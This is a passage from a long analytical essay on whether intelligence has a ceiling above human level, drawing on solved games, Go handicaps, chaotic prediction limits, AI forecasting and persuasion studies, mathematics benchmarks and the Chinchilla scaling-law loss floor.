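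Natural selection would have stopped raising human intelligence where the drawbacks of a further increase matched the benefits, and the drawbacks were large. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and children depend on adults for many years while they learn. These limits weaken one possible reply to Bostrom, which is that selection should have kept raising such a useful trait until more of it was no longer worth having, so perhaps humans are already near the top.

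Natural selection also favours only a narrow range of the benefits of intelligence. Someone who invents a better fish trap needs extra food for her larger brain, but her neighbours can copy the trap within a week, so her children gain little over theirs. Yudkowsky adds that selection favoured hunting and arguing over the meat, and he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with a brain that evolved for those tasks. If people did reach the point of diminishing returns, they reached it for a hunter's life, which is weak evidence about how much room for improvement remains in mathematics.

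Machines don't have to be born, run on as little energy as a brain or spend twenty years growing up, so the point where evolution stopped isn't an upper bound for them. But we still don't know how much they would gain by going past it.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expects machines to become more intelligent than people but doubts that they will improve explosively. One of his arguments is that intelligence may have limits beyond those set by physics. His example is Dunbar's number. Primates with bigger brains live in bigger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh grants that we have no reason to think people are at or near the limit of intelligence, but he sees equally little reason to think the limit is far above us.

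Dunbar's number is an odd example for this purpose because it depends on brain size, and a larger brain would presumably have a higher limit.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees that limits exist but replies that they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice". This is also only a possibility. Yampolskiy has a better answer to the problem of diminishing returns, which Walsh also raises, as Chalmers did. Gains that halve each time add up to a limited total, but gains that shrink more slowly can add up without limit, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That sum grows very slowly, though, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

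They also disagree about Vinge's sped-up dog. Walsh doubts that it would ever play chess. Yampolskiy thinks it might after thousands of years of training, because brains are adaptable, and he cites research on people who think almost normally with most of their brain missing. In the case he refers to, fluid had squeezed a French civil servant's brain into a thin layer. The man had a job and a family, but his IQ was 75, so the case is weaker than Yampolskiy suggests. It shows how much damage a human brain can survive, but not what a healthy dog's brain could learn.

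Walsh's two possibilities don't seem equally likely to me. Human intelligence may have stopped increasing because of pelvis size, food and long childhoods. If so, it would be a coincidence for the limit of all possible minds to lie just above us, since those constraints don't determine that limit. Walsh's low limit is much more plausible if human intelligence stopped increasing because extra intelligence no longer helped.

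Hsu describes some evidence that extra ability keeps helping even near the top of the human range. A long-running American study tested children before they were 13 and followed those in the top 1%. By middle age, the highest-scoring group were about six times as likely as the lowest-scoring to hold a patent, and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Universities give places to whoever is ahead, even by a little, so these ratios don't measure how much better the top group's work was. But we wouldn't expect such large differences if extra ability had stopped helping at a lower level.

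## Tasks whose best possible performance can be known

Patents and doctorates suggest that extra ability helped the highest-scoring children, but they don't show how close any of them came to the best possible work, because nobody knows what that would be. Researchers do know the best possible performance on a few tasks. Computer scientists have proved what perfect play achieves in some games, and physicists can calculate how far ahead anyone could predict certain kinds of motion.

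Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an AI Impacts essay, that headroom can be small for two opposite reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do it well, like predicting a fair coin toss. They call the second case a low ceiling.

### Games with a known answer

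Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers, or draughts, in 2007, after running computers on the problem for most of 18 years. They proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but they had to examine only a tiny share of them, because one good reply to each of the opponent's moves is enough to prove that a player can avoid losing.

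At least one person came close to that standard. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years. In 1992 he played Schaeffer's program, Chinook, and won four games, lost two and drew 33. So even when a game is far too big for anyone to search, the best player can have little room to improve, at least if we judge by losses.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and his colleagues very nearly solved Texas hold'em poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program, Cepheus. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open each hand, and a player who folded every hand would lose three quarters of one on average. Nobody can calculate this figure for a professional, because they would need to know what she would do with every possible hand. In 2008 an earlier program, Polaris, beat a team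 of professionals by three matches to two, with one tied. Researchers later found that a perfect opponent could have beaten Polaris heavily, so the professionals were probably some way from perfect too.

A perfect poker player can't lose on average, but doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. A player who bluffs constantly could win more than Cepheus would against someone who folds too often, though a better opponent would punish the bluffing. Solving a game gives the ceiling against the best opposition, but a player may be able to win more against a particular weak opponent.

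Databases called tablebases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings, though nobody has solved the full game. The longest forced win in these positions takes 549 moves. People can play badly even with only four pieces. In the 1970s Ken Thompson's database showed that a king and queen can beat a king and rook in at most 31 moves. Walter Browne, who won the US championship six times, bet that he could do it against the database within the 50 moves the rules allow, and failed. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Part of the gap between his first attempt and perfect play had come from never having faced a perfect defence.

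### How far professionals thought they were from perfect Go

No one has solved Go on a full-sized board either, but its players can measure differences in skill by how many extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even. Professionals could therefore guess how many stones they would need against a perfect player, whom they usually call God.

In *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, BobMyers (2005) cites a remark in Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO* that most estimates put God three ranks, or about three stones, above top professionals. One professional reportedly said he wouldn't bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap. In the forum discussion *Human level far below the optimum*, one player recalls an old story that a top professional claimed he could play God with a three-stone handicap, and another thinks the professional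 was Otake Hideo. All of these accounts are second-hand, and some may be versions of the same story.

BobMyers also attempted a calculation, assuming that experts who study a lost game afterwards find a clear win for the loser in half of all cases. A professional who played as well as those experts analyse would win 75% of games against an equal instead of 50%, which he takes to be worth about 1.5 stones. He then guessed that perfect play is three times as far ahead as expert analysis, which would make a perfect player 4.5 stones stronger than the professional. A reader who had watched professional commentaries for a year and a half doubted that experts find clear wins nearly so often.

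AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, then beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. That July, a post in *DeepMind think AlphaGo can give 2 stones handicap to top* (2016) reported that AlphaGo could perhaps give a professional two stones, though nobody had tested this. In January 2018 the Chinese program FineArt gave two stones to Ke Jie, another top player, and won. In December 2019 Lee took two stones in two games against the Korean program HanDol, winning one and losing the other. Players now commonly estimate that a top professional needs two or three stones against the strongest programs, but this estimate rests on scattered games.

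The programs have therefore closed most or all of the three-stone gap that professionals estimated between themselves and perfect play, and they still aren't perfect, since newer versions keep beating older ones. The professionals' estimate was probably too low, but we can't tell by how much, and four stones could still be enough. A user in *How much stronger can AI be?* remembers Shin Jinseo, the leading player of the early 2020s, saying that he was three stones from perfect and would bet everything he had on a four-stone game. Another user replied that Shin wouldn't say that today.

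Professionals were much worse at judging a particular rival than at estimating perfect play. Before his match against AlphaGo, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Ke lost online to a later version and then wrote that not one person had touched the edge of the truth of Go. Professionals' estimates of perfect play may have been better because Go players had centuries of experience with handicap games and knew what a three-stone difference felt like.

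However, handicap stones measure more than distance from perfect play. A player in the *DeepMind think AlphaGo can give 2 stones handicap to top* thread distinguishes someone who plays perfectly from an omnipotent being. Another, in *How much stronger can AI be?*, suggests that perfect play may be weaker in handicap games than people expect. A perfect player who gives five stones sees that every move loses against a perfect reply, and so has no reason to prefer a move that sets a trap. A player who knew what mistakes people make might give more stones than a perfect player could.

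### The size of a gap depends on its unit

A player in *How strong is Alphago (blitz mode) ?* asked what a 99% chance of beating a top professional amounts to in stones or in Elo points. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the player's lead in points, and a draw counts as half a win. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. With a lead of 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. So the answer to his question is about 800 Elo points.

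One player in *Human level far below the optimum* claimed that chess programs are 400 to 800 points short of perfect play. Another asked for a source, and the replies don't give one. Most experts believe that the starting position in chess is a draw. If so, nobody can beat a perfect player, and an imperfect player scores only by drawing. The claimed gap therefore implies how often chess programs would draw against a perfect player.

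| Elo points below perfect play | The perfect player's score | Draws in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 55% | 900 |
| 400 | 91% | 182 |
| 800 | 99% | 20 |
| 1,320 | 99.95% | 1 |

A program that drew nine games out of ten against a perfect player and lost the other would be rated only 35 points lower. The strongest programs now draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from openings that favour one side. A program could therefore improve a great deal while its rating hardly changed.

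Piece handicaps can reveal differences in strength that don't show when games end in draws. The stronger side starts without, say, a pawn or a knight and has to win from a bad position. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo played without one of its knights. A few years later, developers adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, for such games, and it beat grandmasters in fast games despite giving them a knight. Smerdon had more time for each move, so the results don't show that a program can always overcome a knight handicap, but they suggest that it can be about a knight better than a grandmaster who has only a few minutes to think.

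Elo and stones don't convert at a fixed rate either, because a stone makes more difference between stronger players. Players in *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* (2022) estimate that a two-stone handicap is worth about 450 Elo points among professionals if White gets no komi, the points that normally make up for moving second. They estimate that removing komi alone is worth 150, so each further stone adds about 300, and a player 300 points ahead should win 85% of games. But in statistics that a reader quotes to BobMyers, a player one rank stronger wins only about 65% of games at most amateur levels.

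Near perfect play, Elo ratings and handicap stones could give very different measures of how far a player is from perfect. In *Human level far below the optimum*, zermelo imagines a player who is over 1,000 Elo points below perfect play, yet too strong for a perfect player to give even a one-stone handicap. The perfect player wins almost every game, but by a margin worth less than one stone. Zermelo would call the weaker player close to perfect, though someone betting on the next game would not.

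### Why better measurement buys so little time

Some tasks have a low ceiling because of chaos, in which tiny differences at the start soon lead to completely different results. If a forecaster's measurements are slightly off, by an amount δ, the error in the forecast after a time *t* is roughly

error = δ × e^(λ*t*)

A small initial error δ grows exponentially at a rate λ that depends on the system. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after a time of ln(Δ/δ)/λ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to that time. If the error doubles every hour, each thousandfold improvement adds about ten hours, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

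AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* analyzes a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, and the player wants to keep the ball between them as long as possible. If the ball hits a disk a small distance of *x* cm from the intended point, the surface there is tilted by at least *x*/2 radians relative to the surface at that point, because the disk is round. The rebound goes off course by twice that angle, so after 5 cm the ball is at least 5*x* cm from its intended path.

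Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows after twelve bounces to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of one could miss it. A player who aims to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after about three bounces, and a millionfold gain in precision raises that to about twelve.

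Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely we can fix the ball's position and speed together, and the limit shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram steel ball, the smallest useful uncertainty in position is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces if nothing else disturbed the ball. AI Impacts says the principle limits precision to the width of an atom, which is about ten million times too large, but correcting this adds only about ten bounces.

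Even after those 22 bounces, a forecaster could predict what share of a million balls would still be between the disks, though not where any one ball would go. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than we do. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

### Two weeks of weather

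According to Heninger and Johnson, a simulation predicts the weather more than about ten days ahead less accurately than a guess based on past weather at the same place. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasters could not keep predicting further ahead just by improving their measurements, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones.

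Suppose forecasters gain three days by observing features half as wide as before. In a standard theory of turbulence, forecasts of features half as wide fail after about 63% as long, so the next halving gains 1.9 days, the one after that 1.2, and so on. All the halvings together gain only about eight days. If errors grew at a single rate λ, forecasters could keep gaining time without limit by measuring more precisely.

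Lorenz estimated that nobody could predict individual clouds more than about an hour ahead, or the largest weather patterns more than a few weeks. Meteorologists usually put the overall limit at about two weeks. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues got about the same figure by running detailed simulations from almost identical starting conditions. They estimated that cutting the current errors in those conditions to a tenth would let forecasts reach up to five days further ahead.

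In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned this limit using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They made two forecasts a day for all of 2020, repeatedly adjusting the starting conditions of each to make it match what later happened. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

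Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days, so part of the gain came from correcting the measurements and part was probably specific to GraphCast.

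A more basic problem appeared in 2023, when Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting points that differed only very slightly. In simulations based on physics, such differences grow quickly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they didn't. A model that misses this growth would make the weather seem predictable indefinitely. So the two-week limit may be too low, but these models can't yet show that it is. Even if the limit were a month, a perfect forecaster would still know nothing useful about the weather on a particular day next year.

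### Control instead of prediction

Professional pinball players score very well even though nobody can predict the ball's path for long. AI Impacts explains that they catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that score points and return it, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Readers discussing *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong thought this undermined its argument. One quoted Gwern Branwen's claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue.

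Each side is right about a different task. The number of bounces a pinball player can plan has a low ceiling if she may not touch the ball after launching it. No one has shown a similar ceiling on the score in ordinary pinball.

If the player can nudge the ball after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre of the path she wants, it will be about half a millimetre off at the next disk. She then corrects it again, so the error never builds up and she can keep the ball bouncing for as long as she likes. Without the nudges, even a player with atomic precision can count on only about twelve bounces. One of the readers points out that, in general, fast correction, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is also chaotic, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place because they react so quickly. A very fast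 mind would have an advantage in controlling chaotic systems even if it predicted no better than we do.

AI Impacts says that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but adds that whoever controls a chaotic system must be able to feed a signal into it. Nobody can nudge the atmosphere precisely enough to control it. The same reader suggests that we could still reduce hurricane damage by changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people build houses on the coast. That plan doesn't require a forecast of any particular storm.

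### Sotala's reply

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from them. He expects machines to do better through simulation and pattern recognition. When experts imagine how a situation will develop, they seem to manage about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle tens of thousands of variables. In pattern recognition, programs given only a person's Facebook "likes" described that person's personality slightly more accurately than friends did.

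Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Sotala points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. Someone in 1850 might have concluded that nobody could ever forecast the next day's storms, mistaking the limits of their own methods for a limit on everyone.

The reply is strongest where the data contain information that people fail to extract, and it doesn't help where there is nothing more to extract. For example, if a pinball's launch is known only to the width of an atom, using ten thousand variables won't extend the forecast much past the twelfth bounce. Sotala doesn't say how much accuracy the extra variables would add, and probably nobody could, because the amount varies by subject.

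Sotala also thinks that skill depends less on long plans than people suppose. He retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet, so the lieutenant ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He hadn't predicted the collapse, but he noticed in time that something was wrong. Sotala thinks no mind could make a single plan that covers every possibility. A machine that noticed and adapted faster could still do much better than people, as a good chess player beats a novice without planning the whole game at the first move.

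### What a limit on one task implies for others

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to arguments from chaos much as Branwen objected to arguments from complexity, because they apply just as well to people. The post has a point, since chaos limits how well both squirrels and people can predict next month's weather, yet people still do far better in a storm because they build houses.

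A low ceiling on one task also matters less to a general intelligence, because there is usually more than one way to reach a goal. No forecaster can tell a couple whether it will rain on their wedding day six weeks from now, but they can hire a hall to stay dry. The low ceiling on forecasting would limit them only if every way to reach their goal depended on the forecast, as it would if they were betting money on rain that day. No amount of intelligence could then do better than the odds based on past years.

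The solved games are harder to generalise from. They have fixed rules and a clear result, and researchers could solve them only because they were small enough or had enough structure. Even among these games, Tinsley came close to perfect play in checkers while Browne struggled with a four-piece chess endgame, so we can't assume a typical gap between human and perfect performance and apply it to medicine or engineering.

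The professionals' fairly good guess about the best possible play in Go would also be hard to match in other fields. They had played thousands of games against stronger and weaker opponents, with handicap stones to measure the difference in skill. A doctor has no equivalent measure and often never learns whether a better diagnosis was possible.

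## What AI systems above human level show

If an AI system beats the best people at a task, the task's ceiling must be above their level, at least with the resources the system used, but the win doesn't show how far above. A loss to people doesn't set an upper bound either, because a different system might win.

The most informative tasks are those where someone argued in advance that people were already near the ceiling. A machine that beats people at one of these tasks raises the lower bound on the ceiling and is evidence against that argument.

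### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attribute to speed. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, because many have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that chance makes unavoidable, and people are already close to that limit. For example, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

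The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, illustrates how irreducible error works. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of winning each of many elections. A forecaster who always says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. One who always says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The second forecaster is ten percentage points off every time but can improve that score by only 0.01.

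But the 0.21 is irreducible only if nobody can tell which of the elections the government is more likely to win. If better analysis could sort them into those it has a 95% chance of winning and those it has a 5% chance of winning, the expected error would fall below 0.05. A better forecaster may be able to foresee what looks like chance to a worse one, so the prediction depends on how much of people's error is really chance.

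### Champion debaters against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of persuasion, with four experiments, 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted about something non-political.

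| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations at work | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
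| AI systems | A prompt telling them to provide information | About 13 |

No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p.

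These results don't test the prediction as worded. People give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Giving away part of £1 is even weaker evidence. The prediction also allowed people to have teams and simple tools, but the debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

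The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If champion debaters had been close to the limit of persuasion in a 14-minute text conversation, no machine could have shifted opinions 50% more than they did. There may be less room to exceed human level in lasting persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

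### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included what Brent crude oil would cost and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot.

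So the ceiling in that tournament is higher than the level its human entrants reached. But they weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI models and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

A second comparison is with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute said the evidence that AI systems outperform superforecasters was weaker. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions.

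Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although research shows that teams do better. It also pointed out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A bot can score well by copying the price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it.

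*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That may turn out to be right about forecasting, but it is premature, because none of these contests set AI against a team of trained people with tools, working on geopolitical questions and updating as the news came in. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its complaint about teams matches the prediction's wording.

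### How much room forecasting might have

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. He starts from Daniel Reeves's argument that the ceiling is low. In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched so that games stay hard to predict. World events seem easier to predict. Always guessing 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and Metaculus's professionals improve on that by 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the football markets. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of it is due to chance.

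Alexander then uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professionals 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If the best forecasters were as far from the limit as the best chess players seem to be, AI would reach 85. He calculates that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, a forecaster at 56 would on average say 54%, and one at 85 would say 62%.

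He describes the arithmetic as napkin maths, but the bigger weakness is that each estimate assumes forecasting has about as much room for improvement as something else did, which is what the estimates are supposed to find out. Even at his highest estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain, so an AI could forecast far better than any human and still be unsure about next year's elections.

Progress in AI might give better evidence. Hindustan Times suggests that improving AIs could reveal how much of the future is unknowable. If many systems with different methods and data all stopped improving at the same level, we would have some reason to think they had reached a limit. Most current systems rely on the same few language models, so they might share the same blind spots.

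### The top of a mathematics test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

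Saturation means that a test no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for any heavier weight. Astra would score about the same on Tier 4 as a mind that could solve far harder problems, so its score doesn't show how high mathematical ability can go.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be lower than it looks, because correct answers lose marks where the answer key is wrong. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

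A full score on a math test doesn't show that an AI system is better than every mathematician, because the people who wrote the problems knew the answers. Open problems are a better test of that, since nobody has solved them.

### Has anyone verified the Navier–Stokes proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model had proved that such a flow can break down. Genewein and colleagues specify that the proof is for the forced version, in which an outside force also acts on the fluid. The official problem statement accepts a breakdown of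 this kind.

OpenAI published a written proof and a translation into Lean. When Lean accepts a proof, every step in the code follows from the ones before, but people still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one and that the code doesn't assume anything extra. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that by 20 September nobody outside OpenAI seemed to have announced such a check.

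A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code and the written proof don't match (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 6 October 2026). The code often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change than the corresponding results in the written proof do, so Lean's check of the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

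At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. A computer has checked the code, and at least one outside expert believes it solves the problem, but mathematicians have not confirmed the written proof. If the code does solve the problem, the ceiling on mathematics is above anything people had managed on this problem in 90 years. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had solved another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, so the claim can't yet raise any lower bound.

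### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for the model from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the higher one with features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

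A harness is part of the resource budget, like the clerk's pencil and paper. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher score is the better lower bound because the model and harness together solved nearly everything. If the foundation had tried only the standard harness, someone might have concluded that Astra couldn't work out a third of the games. Any low score could underestimate a model in the same way, since a better harness might exist.

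High scores can mislead too. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack good methods for measuring how machines think. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, is a warning. He tapped out answers with his hoof, but he knew when to stop from small movements that his questioners made without realising it. A bot that copies market prices similarly gets its answers from other people.

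### Faster, more often or better

Even an accurate score doesn't show whether a system won through speed, number of attempts or quality of thought. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this for persuasion. Their AI systems normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to replies about as short and as slow as the debaters', the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

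The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it said. With a limit of 55 words every minute and a half, the experiment found no evidence that the AI was more persuasive than a coached champion. A better persuader might still be possible within that limit, but these systems don't demonstrate one.

Forecasting may be similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. The author also lists weaknesses that developers should be able to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, and infers that the bots are not close to their ceiling.

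In mathematics, making more attempts can greatly improve a system's chance of finding a proof. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a certain proof on each try, it has a 99.3% chance of finding it at least once in 500 independent tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This works only if something can tell a correct proof from the failed attempts, as Lean can. Making 500 different predictions about an election doesn't help a forecaster in this way, because nobody can check them until the votes are counted.

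OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work if they all ran the whole time. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents produced around 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A person reading day and night would need roughly 700 years to read them all. A result on the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

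A later set of results depended much less on using many agents. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. If the proofs are correct, the model didn't need many agents working together, although 4,000 problems gave it many chances to find some suited to its abilities.

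To separate speed from quality, we would still have to know whether a good mathematician with enough time would have found the same proofs. For most of these problems, nobody knows how hard people had tried.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal a limit

One result can't show how far away the ceiling is, and an early trend may not either, because growth towards a near limit and growth towards a distant one can look almost identical at first. In this invented example, two abilities both start at 1 and roughly double each year at first, then slow as they approach their limits along the same kind of S-shaped curve.

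| Year | Limit of 100 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 |

In year 3 the two abilities differ by about 6%, although one limit is a hundred times higher than the other. Ordinary measurement error could hide a difference that small. By the time the difference is obvious, the first ability has grown much of the way to its limit. Genewein and colleagues expect something to slow AI's growth in this way eventually, but say nobody knows when.

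A curve can flatten for reasons other than a real ceiling on the ability, so we still have to find out why it did. The scores may have reached the top of the test, or developers may have run short of data or money. Their method may also have reached its limit while another could go further.

Even short-term extrapolations go wrong. Alexander recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

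### The floor on predicting text

One well-known trend does have a limit written into its formula. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to predict the next token in a text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Their results fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

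*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but the 1.69 remains. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. This corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. According to the formula, a model of unlimited size with unlimited data would reach only 18%.

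The 1.69 is a floor on the error in predicting the next word, so it doesn't show that intelligence has a ceiling just above a model from 2022. Some error is unavoidable because no mind could be sure of the word that follows "My sister's name is". The figure is also an estimate from a fitted curve, and when Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got about 1.82.

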